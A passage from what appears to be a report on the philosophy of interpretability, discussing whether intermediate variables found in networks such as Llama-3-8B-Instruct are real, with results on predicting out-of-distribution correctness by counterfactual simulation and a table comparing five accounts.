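If both pairs differ and D is larger, this gives the wrong answer only when D is more than 199 times E. The network therefore works on inputs far beyond the digits 0 and 1. For example, it correctly answers "yes" on the input 0, 1, 0, 2.

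For M*, the result depends on how D2's rule extends to new inputs. If the rule compares the objects in each pair, M predicts its behaviour on any number of kinds of object, but if it only stores answers for sixteen binary inputs, M does not predict its behaviour on any others.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables located in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary inputs could predict when the model would answer unusual ones correctly. The five tasks were indirect object identification, price comparisons, factual recall, multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. They changed each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the rule for the right answer.

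Their best method, counterfactual simulation, is a form of patching. For the indirect object task, the variable is the position of the right name, and the method works like this:

1. Use DAS on ordinary inputs to find directions that hold the position.
2. Run the model on a new input, and work out from its answer whether it chose the first or the second name.
3. Patch the position from this run into runs on several ordinary inputs that the model gets right.
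4. Count how often the model then gives the name in the chosen position.

A high count suggests that the answer to the new input came through the usual mechanism, so the method predicts that the answer is right. The experimenter can make this prediction without knowing the correct answer.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with a probe they trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the last token of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

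| Change to the task | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency format in price comparisons | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Names from another language in the indirect object task | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Different examples in the prompt for factual recall | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

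Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its advantage came mainly from the unusual inputs. On ordinary price comparisons, the last-token probe did better, scoring 0.955 against 0.907. A new currency format cut the probe's score to 0.627, apparently because the probe had learned signs of success that did not hold in the new format.

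Locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but some in early layers had high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They propose that, between two locations with similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

These results support the view that variables with a causal role predict new behaviour well. They are weaker evidence about which algorithm a network runs, because Huang and colleagues took their algorithms from earlier work and predicted only whether an answer would be right. For the exam questions, the algorithm covered little more than the multiple-choice format.

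The false carry variable also worked on new sums, so success on new inputs isn't enough to show that a variable is real. Geiger and colleagues report that Shea's account requires the variable to play a pivotal part in the system's own ability to generalise. That condition can exclude the false carry, which probably plays no such part, since Llama's accuracy barely changed when Sutter and colleagues removed it.

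A real variable can also look absent if the system fails for some other reason. A child who can't tell up from down will get arrows wrong even if they compare everything else correctly. A fair test therefore needs new inputs that the system can tell apart.

### Variables as modelling tools

Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, argues that neuroscientists borrow concepts and notation from computing because these help them describe causes inside the brain. Engineers similarly use equations for fluids to model traffic jams, and hospital teams have borrowed methods from Formula 1 pit crews for moving patients out of surgery. The engineers don't have to decide whether traffic is really a fluid. On this account, we can understand why computational explanations of the brain succeed by learning what the borrowed tools are good for, without a definition of a computer that brains satisfy.

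Intermediate variables are useful for leaving out irrelevant variation, as when an engineer labels a high current 1 and a low current 0. They also break a long process into steps. In models of colour vision, for example, early steps add up signals from the eye's cone cells, weight the totals, and add or subtract them.

Richmond's argument is about brains and computers, but a similar one applies to intermediate variables. Once a researcher has described what each intervention on a network does, and for which purposes B1 is a useful summary, asking whether the network really contains B1 would add nothing.

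One objection is that a tool could then fit anything, even a rock warming in the sun. Richmond replies that scientists already limit what their models can mean. A model of a process has to describe its causes, and background knowledge helps to determine which parts could be causes. For example, the strengths of connections between neurons can correspond to a term in a model of memory only if those connections help to produce memory in the required way.

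This deals with the rock example but brings back much of the original question. People who ask whether B1 is real usually want to know whether some part of the network has the causal role that B1 has in the model. Richmond accepts that such questions have answers and that scientists need them. The argument removes the need to decide whether something is a computer, but it gives no reason to stop testing where a variable is or what it does.

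### The accounts compared

The table applies each account to the hand-built network, M* and the carry variable in Llama. Geiger and colleagues discuss the first two cases, but most of the conclusions in the table are this report's own inferences from the accounts.

| Account | B1 in the hand-built network | B1 in M* | Carry variable in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Real | Real if any one-to-one map is allowed | Approximately real, but so is a carry that adds 3 |
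| Information, use and error | Real | Real if an operation on two rules counts as a state; not if D1 has to hold B1 | Probably not real, because removing it hardly affects addition |
| Natural parts | Real | Not real if D2's rule is a single step | Probably not real, because the map seems to join unrelated directions |
| Behaviour on new inputs | Real over a wide range of numbers | Depends on how D2's rule treats new inputs | Probably not real, because Llama does not seem to need it for new sums |
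| Modelling tool | M is a good model | M predicts the answers but misleads anyone who edits D1 | Useful for changing answers, but a poor model of how Llama adds |

Under all five accounts, B1 is real in the hand-built network, and a variable is not real just because a probe can read it. Most of the accounts also count against the carry variable, though self-repair could still overturn the evidence that Llama does not need it. The accounts differ on M* because they differ on what counts as changing B1. B1 can be controlled if a single intervention may rewrite two rules, but if an intervention must change a part that was already there, the only candidate is D1, which has no effect.

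Most of the accounts allow a variable to be more or less real. On the account based on control, the degree could be the IIA, measured for a particular behaviour and set of interventions. Harding's conditions involve amounts of information and damage, both relative to a task. On the account based on new inputs, a variable becomes better established as it explains behaviour over a wider range, so B1 could be real for shapes and faces but not for arrows. Richmond says that explanations can be more or less computational, depending on how much they borrow from computing, and judges them by the aims of the scientists who use them.

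Mechanists hold that whether a system's parts carry out the steps of an algorithm should not depend on who is studying it, though they can allow that the system's function depends on the organisms whose goals it serves. This view is attractive for the hand-built network, whose parts are easy to list, but to apply it to a trained network, researchers would first have to agree on what the network's parts are.
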